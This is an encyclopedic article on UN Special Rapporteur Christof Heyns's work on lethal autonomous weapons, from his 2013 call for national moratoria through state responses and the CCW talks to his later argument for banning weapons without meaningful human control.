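# Christof Heyns on lethal autonomous robotics: from the 2013 moratorium call to meaningful human control

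## Heyns's UN mandate and the debate he entered

Christof Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African human rights lawyer and a professor at the University of Pretoria. From 2010 to 2016 he was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing. He later sat on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In arms policy he is best known for a 2013 report that asked states to suspend work on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own, and for later arguing that states should ban such weapons when they are not under meaningful human control. His predecessor had already raised the subject at the UN in 2010, and by the end of 2012 Human Rights Watch had called for a ban and the US Department of Defense had issued a policy.

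### The post and its powers

The UN Commission on Human Rights created Heyns's post in 1982, according to *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a compendium of the rapporteurs' work. A rapporteur writes to governments about alleged killings, visits countries, issues public statements and makes recommendations in a yearly report to the Human Rights Council, which has since replaced the Commission. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) begins by listing such work, including a visit to Turkey, joint statements on death sentences in Iran and a call for an inquiry into abuses in North Korea. A rapporteur needs a government's consent to visit, and Heyns was then still waiting for Sri Lanka, Madagascar and Pakistan to accept his requests.

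A rapporteur cannot bind states or even make them answer questions. Philip Alston, a New York University law professor who held the post before Heyns, had asked the United States to disclose the legal basis for its targeted killings and the number of people killed. In his 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Alston wrote that the US government had in effect refused to deal with him or the Council directly, while unnamed officials defended the policy in the press.

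The mandate covered weapons because they bear on the right to life. International human rights law forbids arbitrary killing in peace and in war, and no state may suspend that rule, even in an emergency. The rapporteurs' work on unmanned weapons began with a missile strike, allegedly by a US drone, that killed six men in a car in Yemen on 3 November 2002. Another chapter of the compendium, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recounts that Asma Jahangir, then the rapporteur, asked Washington how the strike complied with international law. Heyns saw autonomous weapons as a further step in the same direction, because a drone removes its operator from the place of the killing and an autonomous weapon would also remove people from the decision to kill. In 2016 he also argued that the Council should stay involved because other UN bodies did not play the same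 role on policing, so there would be a "protection gap" if the Council left these weapons alone.

### Lethal autonomous robotics and the loop

Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition was a useful starting point because the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both endorsed it, although they disagreed about policy. Heyns considered the machine's own "choice" of target and of lethal force the important element. He put "choice" in quotation marks and warned that a robot's autonomy has nothing to do with free will or moral agency.

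He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. Automatic machines, such as household appliances, work in structured, predictable settings, whereas an autonomous machine can operate in open, changing surroundings. Its behaviour may therefore be unpredictable, especially in the chaos of battle or when it interacts with other autonomous systems.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and fires, as the operator of an armed drone does. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, the machine does both without supervision. Heyns noted that even then people remain in a "wider loop", because they programme the goals and decide when to switch the weapon on or off.

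Supervision may mean little in practice, because robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no usable access to the information behind them. Heyns concluded that humans are then in fact out of the loop, whatever the formal arrangement, and that the weapon counts as a LAR. Alston had already cited research finding that operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. That finding concerns workload rather than machine speed, but it also suggests that a person with the power to intervene may be unable to use it well.

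Some existing weapons were hard to place in these categories. Heyns wrote in 2013 that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He listed several partly autonomous systems already in use, including the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft; South Korean sentry robots, which humans operated but which had an "automatic mode"; and Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters after launch. Alston had placed the Harpy among weapons with a person in the loop. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, instead includes it among deployed weapons that need no human approval of the specific target. By that description, the Harpy seems to meet Heyns's own definition of LARs, unless he meant to limit the term to weapons that target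 people.

### The law on killing in war and in policing

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that strike civilians and fighters indiscriminately. Heyns gave the example of having to decide whether a man holding a large piece of metal is a civilian or a combatant in plain clothes.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander who can destroy an enemy headquarters beside an occupied apartment block has to decide how much risk to the residents the strike justifies. The answer can change within hours because, as Heyns pointed out, a target's value depends on the moment in the conflict. Lawyers rely on standards such as good faith and the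 "reasonable military commander", and Heyns left open whether programmers could ever translate those standards into code.

Human rights law restricts force by police more strictly than the law of war restricts force by soldiers. A soldier may ordinarily shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not shoot a suspect who poses none, and must try less-than-lethal means first where they are available. Alston's 2010 study of targeted killings, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concluded that drone killings outside armed conflict would almost never be lawful, and that the death of a bystander in such a strike would be an arbitrary deprivation of life. In remarks quoted in UN News's *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, Heyns said the standards differ because a state stands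 in a very different relationship to people under its protection than to its enemies in war. He expected LARs to have particular difficulty meeting the stricter standard, and he worried that governments would use them against demonstrators and domestic opponents.

### Two forums with different powers

Heyns reported to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly to promote and protect human rights in peace and war. The Council can adopt a resolution by majority vote, over the objections of powerful states, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

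The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 arms treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as incendiary ones, and bind the states that accept them. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol. This gives a veto to the militarily advanced states whose weapons are at issue, though any rule they did accept would carry more weight than a Council resolution. When Heyns presented his report in May 2013, some states wanted an arms control body to take over, and Brazil and France named the CCW, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states parties agreed that November to hold a first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

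### Positions on the table by early 2013

In his 2010 report, Alston asked for expert advice before anyone settled on a rule. He called on the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives of states, human rights and humanitarian lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. He wanted the group to consider safety standards at least as good as those for comparable manned weapons, reliability tests before deployment, and recording systems that would let investigators reconstruct an unlawful killing. It could also consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Alston thought robotic technology might improve compliance with the law if designers built in legal requirements from the start, and he criticised human rights organisations for a "catch-up mentality" towards new technology. Heyns had succeeded him by the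 time the report reached the General Assembly's human rights committee, and the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune attributed Alston's words to Heyns.

Human Rights Watch went further on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It called on governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any existed. Human Rights Watch (2012) gave two main reasons: machines would lack the human qualities that check the killing of civilians, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. At the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) also warned that investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine could soon make the weapons impossible to stop. The proposed ban allowed defensive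 systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which Human Rights Watch regarded as automatic because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could make better ethical decisions in combat than human soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, and engineers could programme them to follow IHL and their rules of engagement. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would stop the weapon from using lethal force in breach of those rules. Heyns gave an example that shows the appeal of this argument. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, while a robot could move closer and fire only after the stranger had fired on it. Defenders of the technology added that robots should be compared with real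 soldiers, who make mistakes and sometimes commit atrocities. Some argued that if robots did obey the law better, states might even have a duty to use them.

Critics replied, in Alston's summary, that Arkin's case rested on unproven assumptions about what rules are and how a robot could understand them. People apply legal rules using values that a program may not reproduce. Nobody could settle the dispute by experiment in 2013. Arkin had a design for a governor, but it could enforce the law only if the robot first recognised who was a civilian and judged the value of an attack, and the critics doubted that a robot could do either.

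The US Department of Defense published its policy two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It then sorted weapons by how much they could do alone:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, could use lethal force.
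- Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets.
- Other autonomous weapons could apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment.

Going beyond these limits required approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive the conditions for that approval, except the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need."

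Opponents of the weapons disagreed about the directive. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium", but had reservations about the waivers and about an expiry date no later than 2022. Heyns also praised it as a form of moratorium. Mark Gubrud, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, saw at first glance a "stony rejection" of a ban (*DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012). Gubrud's reading fits the text better in one respect, since the department kept a route to lethal autonomous weapons open and specified who could authorise them. The directive also left "appropriate" undefined, so it did not settle Human Rights Watch's question of whether one operator in charge of a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. The department kept the phrase when it reissued *Autonomy in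 Weapon Systems* in 2023.

### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control", which later became central to Heyns's position, came from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons. UNIDIR credits the group with coining the phrase, and traces "human control" to earlier documents, including a 2010 statement by experts whom the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had convened in Berlin. Boillot's web version of *Killer Robots* is dated 19 April, ten days after the date on Heyns's report, so Heyns called for a moratorium before Article 36 had posted the paper.

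Article 36 was responding to a promise by Lord Astor, a defence minister, who told the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system could be shown to apply the principles of IHL. Article 36 argued that the promise meant little without a definition. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a minimal sense.

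Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named at least three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for fresh consideration of target and context.

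Article 36 based these requirements on its view of the law. The Ministry had described proportionality and distinction as difficult problems for a machine to solve. Article 36 answered that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the rules have force because people who are free to break them choose to comply. Better software would not resolve that objection. The group wanted a treaty that required meaningful human control and prohibited fully autonomous weapons as incompatible with it.

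UNIDIR found the phrase "meaningful human control" more precise than talk of "the loop" and more active than the Pentagon's "judgment", but noted that people could still read it in conflicting ways. Some took control to mean that an operator made every critical decision, including whether to attack each target. Others thought that humans could exercise enough control in advance, by designing a weapon that worked reliably and predictably once released.

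## The 2013 report and the responses to its call for a moratorium

Heyns's report appeared on the Human Rights Council's website on 26 April 2013, three days after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. The campaign wanted a permanent ban, but Heyns asked only for a suspension of most work on LARs while governments and experts decided what to do about them. He had serious objections to the weapons but stated most of them conditionally, which largely explains why he settled on a pause.

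### The argument for a pause

Heyns began with the problem of when to regulate. Before anyone builds a weapon, regulators know little about its risks and cannot easily say what to forbid. Afterwards they know more, but by then powerful interests may block controls. Heyns cited David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology for this dilemma. He added that forecasts could be self-fulfilling, since expectations about LARs would affect how much states invested in them. He wrote in the report that it was almost impossible to tell how close the technology was, but by late May he was less cautious. Associated Press' *UN expert urges moratorium on 'killer robots'* (2013) quoted him as saying "We are pretty close."

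Governments able to build LARs said they did not currently plan to use them. Heyns gave these assurances little weight. Armed forces had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacks because they feared the consequences, but that restraint did not last. The dilemma is a good reason to act early, but it does not settle which rule states should adopt, because they would be writing it before they knew enough. A suspension suits that position because states can lift it when they know more.

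Heyns was also concerned that LARs could make it easier for states to go to war. People hold back from war partly because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill, and LARs would weaken all of these motives in the state that used them. The public might lose interest and leave the decision to officials as a question of money and diplomacy. Heyns also doubted that robots would simply replace ground troops, since a state whose public would not support an invasion might otherwise not attack. LARs could therefore increase total deaths even if they reduced the deaths in each conflict.

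Some writers had objected that this reasoning would also condemn smart bombs and drones, which protect the side that uses them. Heyns replied that reducing soldiers' risk differs in kind from removing it, because a side whose fighters face no danger is engaged in one-sided killing rather than war. This reply only partly works, because drone crews already sit far from danger, and Heyns wrote that LARs would take an existing problem to its extreme. His argument applies more to riskless force in general than to letting machines choose targets.

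Heyns saw arguments both ways on whether lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) could comply with international humanitarian law. It would be hard for a machine to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or to work out from behaviour alone who is taking part in an insurgency. But soldiers misjudge these things too, and better sensors might prevent some of the mistakes that lead to atrocities. Heyns concluded that LARs would probably meet the legal standard in some settings and fail in others. For example, a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might meet it. He asked whether states could sort situations in advance, permitting some and prohibiting others, and he reported a proposal to leave proportionality to commanders while machines handled other parts of the decision. He left open both ideas, which a blanket ban would have ruled out.

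If a LAR killed civilians unlawfully, a court would have to find a responsible person, because a robot has no moral agency. Heyns saw a difficulty with each of the main candidates:

- Military commanders answer for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that rule to apply fairly.
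- Programmers and manufacturers might owe damages under product liability law. But a great many people would help to build a LAR, perhaps without any of them understanding how its parts interact, and victims would have to sue from abroad, often with little money.

If no one could suitably be held responsible, there would be an accountability vacuum, and Heyns thought states should then treat use of the weapon as unlawful. He did not say that this point had arrived. States could assign responsibility before deployment, divide it among several people or change the rules on command. They could also require recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use. But a recording would show what a machine did without making anyone culpable for it, and a person named in advance might have had no way to prevent the killing.

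Heyns then asked whether, even if LARs could obey IHL and would save lives overall, it would still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, whether civilians or enemy fighters. He called this "an overriding consideration", because if such killing was unacceptable in principle, no level of technical skill could justify the weapons. He stated this conditionally, but he did not sound neutral. While setting out the view that a human being must take responsibility for each death, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life. On its own, that sentence would support a ban, but in his conclusions he reported only a "widespread concern" that killing by robots might lower the value of life, and he accepted that LARs could comply with the law in certain circumstances.

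A ban would have assumed an answer to the overriding question and ruled out uses that might protect people. Allowing work to continue risked steps that states could not easily reverse. Heyns therefore put the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy LARs, who would need "considerable proof" to justify specific uses in particular circumstances. Test results could help a state meet that burden on the legal points, but it is hard to see what evidence would meet it on the moral one.

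### What the moratoria would cover

Heyns wanted the Council to ask every state to declare its own moratorium on LARs. At a minimum, each state would stop testing, making and assembling the weapons, would neither acquire them nor transfer them to others, and would not deploy or use them. These moratoria would last until states agreed on an international framework for the weapons' future. He set no end date, so if states never agreed, the moratoria would in effect become a ban.

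The list leaves out research and development, although Heyns noted elsewhere that arms control agreements often restrict them. He also acknowledged that respect for scientific freedom discourages such limits, and that the same robots can serve civilian and military purposes. A laboratory could therefore have continued to design a LAR but not to test one. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces the UN's looser press statement of 30 May, which called for a pause in "development and deployment" but omitted testing.

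Heyns invited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel that would prepare the framework during the suspension. Experts in fields ranging from law and robotics to military operations and philosophy would review the technology, assess the existing law and make recommendations within a year. He also asked states to be more open about how they check the legality of new weapons, and developers to adopt codes of conduct. He hoped Directive 3000.09 would help win international support for moratoria elsewhere.

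### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May. He told the Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war" (South China Morning Post, *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*), close to the phrase Article 36 had published a few weeks earlier. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) collects verbatim transcripts of the debate that followed. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, described the debate as the first in which governments gave their views on these weapons in a multilateral forum.

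Few of them took a position on the moratorium. Sierra Leone endorsed it, as did Cuba, whose delegate added the endorsement to the prepared text. Pakistan wanted to go beyond national moratoria and asked states to consider an international ban. Its delegate pointed out that a CCW protocol already prohibited blinding laser weapons, and argued that the experience with drones showed how hard it is to restrict a technology once it is in use. Pakistan also expected developing countries to suffer most, because they had done so in recent wars. UN Geneva (2013) reported that "several delegations" recommended a ban, but only Pakistan does so in the transcripts. In a separate statement for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, Pakistan only asked whether moratoria would be enough.

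The United Kingdom considered existing international law sufficient and had no plans to support a ban. Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) both reported that Britain had also rejected the moratorium. The British delegate did not mention the moratorium, but its rejection is a fair inference from Britain's view of the law. In Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), the organisation's director, Thomas Nash, called the British position "meaningless and even disingenuous" because neither Parliament nor the public had yet debated the weapons.

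France said that it had no robotic weapons that could fire independently and did not intend to acquire any, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. This position was close to what Heyns wanted, but it expressed France's present intentions, and he had warned that states often abandon such intentions when a weapon offers an advantage.

The United States questioned how new the problem was. It said its Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which it had operated for decades, could meet the report's basic definition of an autonomous weapon. On that reading, Heyns's proposed moratorium would have covered defences already in service, since it made no exception for them. But he had listed similar systems as examples of only partial autonomy.

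Other governments were more tentative. China wanted further study before any action, and Russia warned that the machines could undermine the international legal order. Germany proposed that states include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Switzerland and Brazil supported the expert panel.

States disagreed mainly about which forum should handle the issue. The European Union argued that it belonged mainly in UN arms control bodies because IHL governs the use of weapons. The United Kingdom also preferred a forum other than the Council. The United States wanted one that specialised in IHL and included military and technical experts and the states developing such systems. France proposed the CCW and questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner. Brazil suggested the CCW for negotiating a future regime but wanted the Council to examine the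 issue as well.

According to UN Geneva's summary, Heyns said in his closing reply that both the disarmament and the human rights communities should deal with the subject. The European argument did not cover police use of autonomous weapons, which was part of his case. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it would not restrain a police force that used such a weapon against demonstrators.

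Campaigners' counts of the speakers differ. Wareham gives two dozen states, Article 36 gives 24 and *Consensus* gives 20. Wareham's list reaches 24 by including the European Union, counting Pakistan twice and adding Iraq and Uganda. According to UN Geneva, Iraq spoke about its use of the death penalty and Uganda about displaced people, so 20 is the better count of states that discussed the weapons.

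### Campaigners and critics

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the Council that states should carry out Heyns's recommendations as "a first step" towards a comprehensive ban. Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated the campaign, urged the United States to endorse his call and warned that American self-restraint might not last if other countries deployed the weapons. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers, by contrast, called a moratorium "not a sufficient solution" and demanded an outright ban on development, production and use. It held that distinction and proportionality require human judgement, a view that would leave an expert panel little to decide.

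Heyns meant the pause to leave the outcome open, including the possibility that states would permit some uses. The campaign supported the pause but had already settled on a ban, which gave governments that opposed a ban a reason to distrust the pause as well.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia University, thought even a moratorium was a mistake. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published shortly after the report, they credited Heyns with presenting opposing arguments better than most supporters of a ban. But they expected a moratorium to share many of a ban's defects. States would struggle in practice to distinguish autonomous weapons from highly automated ones. A moratorium would attract those with the least investment in the technology but not those with the most, and the actors who caused most concern would defect. Anderson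 and Waxman preferred national regulation and shared practices under the existing law of armed conflict. They believed the leading developers would take these more seriously than a framework from the UN's human rights bodies.

The debate on 30 May gave Anderson and Waxman some support. The American remarks about Aegis and Patriot showed the difficulty of defining these weapons, and neither Sierra Leone nor Cuba was a leading developer of robotic weapons. Directive 3000.09 fits Anderson and Waxman's prediction less well, since it shows that a leading developer was willing to restrain itself. But the United States chose its own restrictions, so the directive also resembles the national regulation they favoured.

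### The move to the CCW

On 15 November 2013 the CCW's member states agreed to begin talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014). France had asked in May for the issue to be discussed there. The decision did not require anyone to suspend work on the weapons.

Heyns welcomed the decision in his next annual report to the Council, issued in April 2014, but he did not want the Council to drop the subject. He now wrote of "autonomous weapons systems" and gave them four paragraphs. He argued from the use of drones that states might use such weapons outside established armed conflicts. He also argued that a lasting and comprehensive solution would be less likely if disarmament experts worked without human rights experts, or the reverse. His only recommendation on the weapons was that the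 Council keep the issue on its agenda, engage with the disarmament bodies and make its own views known. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted this recommendation in *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014).

The four paragraphs do not repeat the call for moratoria, although Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) reported that they did. But Heyns did not withdraw the call, and on 13 June the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) still asked states to adopt the moratorium as "an interim measure" if they would not yet endorse a ban.

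At a campaign event in June, Heyns described three matters that IHL does not cover but human rights law could. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), lists them as the dignity of people in war, including combatants; the danger to personal security from less-lethal police weapons, such as machines that release tear gas; and operations below the threshold of armed conflict, such as some counter-terrorism. Some of these concerns go beyond the lethal weapons that the CCW had agreed to discuss.

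The Council debated his report on 12 June 2014. By WILPF's count, only nine of 32 speakers mentioned autonomous weapons. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted the Council to stay involved, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to leave the subject to disarmament bodies. China and Russia expressed interest without choosing a forum. The United Kingdom again considered existing law sufficient. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Extrajudicial and Summary Executions and Internally Displaced Persons* (2014) records the British assurance that military personnel would always take part in decisions to employ weapons. Fewer speakers raised the subject than in 2013, probably because the CCW had held its first expert meeting a month earlier.

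Two weeks later the Council unanimously renewed the rapporteur's mandate for three years. Campaigners had hoped the resolution would take up the 2013 report's recommendations. The passage that Reaching Critical Will cited as a basis for further work was much more general. In it, the Council asked the rapporteur to examine situations that early action might keep from getting worse.

### How much the report achieved

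No state declared a moratorium during the 2013 debate, and none seems to have done so in the following year. In his 2014 report, Heyns listed the UN bodies that had taken up the subject. *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), from the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa at his own university, added a House of Commons meeting and a European Parliament resolution, among other responses. Neither list includes a national moratorium or the high-level panel. Heyns and his university had good reason to mention either, so probably neither existed by mid-2014.

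The institute nevertheless credited Heyns with putting the subject on the Council's agenda, and quoted one of his doctoral students, Thompson Chengeta, who described the international response as immediate and comprehensive. Chengeta had helped to write the report and was not impartial, but the claim about the Council is sound. The 2013 debate took place because Heyns had a report to present, and it led governments to state their positions in public. Heyns had consulted experts in New York in October 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, so the report was not simply a product of the campaign.

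Campaigning probably added to the report's effect. Alston had asked the UN for an expert group in 2010, but his request did not set off a comparable debate. By 2013 there was a campaign to lobby for such a debate. Its members advised Heyns while he was writing, and Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries a week before the report appeared. Campaigners then wrote to foreign ministries and, two days before the debate, held an event that representatives of 26 states attended, by Wareham's count.

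Governments that did not want the Council to lead had more influence on the choice of the CCW. France had proposed the CCW and questioned Heyns's panel, and the November decision matched France's preference on both points. The transcripts do not show how far France persuaded the others, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union already wanted to move the discussion elsewhere.

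## How Heyns came to support a ban on weapons without meaningful human control

Heyns first asked the CCW for a ban in April 2015, almost two years after he called for the moratorium. In the meantime he had adopted meaningful human control as the test of which autonomous weapons states should allow. He had also concluded that states should give up a weapon if a machine, rather than a person, decided whom to kill, even if the weapon would save lives. He had left that question open in 2013.

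### A standard before a ban

By March 2014 Heyns was proposing a rule based on the accountability problems raised in his 2013 report. He told experts at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that somebody always activates an autonomous weapon, so a court could in theory hold that person responsible. But the person might say that "the machine did it", and judges might sympathise, because nobody can foresee every way a complex system will react to its surroundings. Since people are accountable for what they control, he argued, all states should have a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack or use of force. His summary of the talk appeared that November in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), so he may have revised the wording.

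Heyns took the idea to the CCW's first expert meeting in May 2014. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints that presentation and the two he gave in April 2015 and April 2016. In 2014 he concentrated on human rights law, which he thought left much less room for autonomous weapons than IHL does. Police often have to judge whether a person intends to attack, and Heyns found it very hard to imagine a machine doing this reliably. A robot that held its fire until someone shot at it might spare civilians in war, but in policing it could not lawfully return deadly fire to protect itself, because police may kill only to protect human life, not an object such as a robot.

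He also described a possible conflict between the right to life and the right to dignity. Autonomous weapons might reduce the number of deaths, but the people they killed would die in a less dignified way. Heyns saw no "quick and easy answer" and refused to rank one right above the other. At this stage, he suggested meaningful human control as a compromise that avoided this choice. Technology could improve some targeting decisions until the threat to dignity became too great.

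He was still tentative in June, when he told the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa that meaningful human control was "perhaps the most promising line of thinking". He hoped to set out some of its elements in his next report to the UN General Assembly. That report came out in August, but its section on unmanned weapons did not use the phrase. Heyns wrote instead about products for police and security firms, including a South African drone for controlling crowds, an American drone that fires an electric dart, and a German system that releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning. He explained in a footnote that he no longer wrote of "lethal" autonomous robotics because the word excluded such less-lethal weapons. He asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene an expert group on less-lethal and unmanned weapons in policing.

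Heyns made the link to control when he presented the report in October. According to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), he objected to police handing their work to machines if this meant losing meaningful control. UN News left out that condition, which made his objection sound broader than it was.

### The argument of April 2015

On 16 April 2015 Heyns put two questions to the CCW about any autonomous weapon. One, "can they do it?", was whether machines could comply with distinction and proportionality at least as well as people. If they could not, they would violate the right to life of civilians and others whom IHL protects. He thought it far from certain that fully autonomous weapons would ever be good enough. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) suggested a version of the Turing test in which experts would try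 to tell from the results of attacks whether a human or a machine had chosen the targets. Machines would pass if their results consistently matched or beat those of humans.

His other question, "should they do it?", was about people a soldier may lawfully kill. IHL determines whether an attack is permissible, but Heyns believed it also assumed a human would then decide whether to go ahead. That person might hold back from an attack that was lawful but awful. A fully autonomous weapon removes this decision and any hope of mercy. Heyns said such a weapon reduces its target to an object, and he compared this with the law on executions, which bars a state from beheading people even where the death penalty is lawful. He thought the people who used such weapons also lost some of their dignity, because they no longer made a moral choice and took responsibility for it.

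Heyns concluded that autonomous weapons were acceptable only as "good tools". A weapon is a tool if people use it to pursue their own objectives, which he treated as another way of describing meaningful human control. He said that a good tool must aim at least as well as people do without it, but then that a targeting aid on a drone would not be a good tool if it merely matched its operator, because there would be no reason to use it. However, a machine that is only as accurate as a soldier may still be worth using because it can keep the soldier out of danger.

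Accountability connected the two questions. Under human rights law, a state violates the right to life by killing someone arbitrarily, and violates it again if nobody is held accountable for the killing. Even an accurate weapon will make some mistakes, and Heyns could not see how anyone would be responsible for them without having had control. A state or company could still pay compensation, but he had told the ICRC meeting that holding a person to account is different and may serve other purposes, such as retribution.

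### Where control begins and ends

Heyns tested the standard on a hostage rescue, thinking of the 276 schoolgirls abducted in Nigeria in April 2014. Police snipers have to fire at the same moment, because any hostage-taker left standing might kill the hostages. A computer links their rifles and fires them only when every sniper has a clear shot. Heyns called this a clear case of meaningful human control because a human has chosen each target, even though the computer fires the rifles.

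The example shows that he did not object to a computer pulling the trigger. But it is an easy case, because the computer chooses only when to fire. The linked rifles do not select targets, so they arguably fall outside his own definition of an autonomous weapon.

A harder example in the 2017 article involves a military commander in a building that also contains civilians and valuable computer records. IHL might permit an air strike flattening the building. A weapon that could go inside, identify the commander and attack no one else would spare the civilians and the records. Although the weapon would find the target itself, Heyns thought humans could potentially have meaningful control, because they had named the target, confined the weapon to a small space and programmed it to strike soon after release. He added that states might still have to forbid such a weapon if others were likely to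 misuse it, just as they ban anti-personnel mines even though a careful army could sometimes use them lawfully.

Heyns left open whether a weapon could be allowed to choose its own targets in an area without civilians. In 2015 he asked what could be wrong with this if the weapon could recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. One argument for allowing it is that the operator has already exercised control by choosing the area. Heyns said this "may be part of the answer" and that the time between activation and attack would also matter. In 2017 he came closer to accepting the argument, describing the choice of area as human control from the "wider loop" and writing that such cases were not necessarily full machine autonomy.

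In this example, the absence of civilians removes most of the worry about accuracy, but it does not protect the dignity of the enemy soldiers, which was the subject of his second question. If choosing the area counts as meaningful control, a fairly distant human decision is enough to protect their dignity. Otherwise, the ban would cover a use that poses little danger to civilians.

Heyns also came to accept a looser standard of human control. In May 2014 he wanted a person to decide afresh on every attack and to ask "in real time" whether there was any alternative. By 2017 he could imagine that programming the robot would be enough if people also had a real chance to override it, which they would not have if events moved too fast. He still required human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not for every release of force.

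### A weapon that saves lives

Heyns said the most difficult question about autonomous weapons was whether states should reject a fully autonomous weapon even if it aimed better than a human and so saved lives on the battlefield. He said that his first inclination, as the UN's expert on the right to life, was that this right should always prevail. But he told the CCW that the lives saved were "a benefit we have to do without".

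Heyns's main reason was that saving some people by letting uncontrolled machines kill others treats those others as a means to an end. He also questioned whether the rights to life and dignity conflict, because he thought the right to life, properly understood, is a right to a dignified life. In the 2017 article he supported this reading with African human rights law. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights recognises dignity as a right of its own, unlike the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, has also used the phrase "dignified life".

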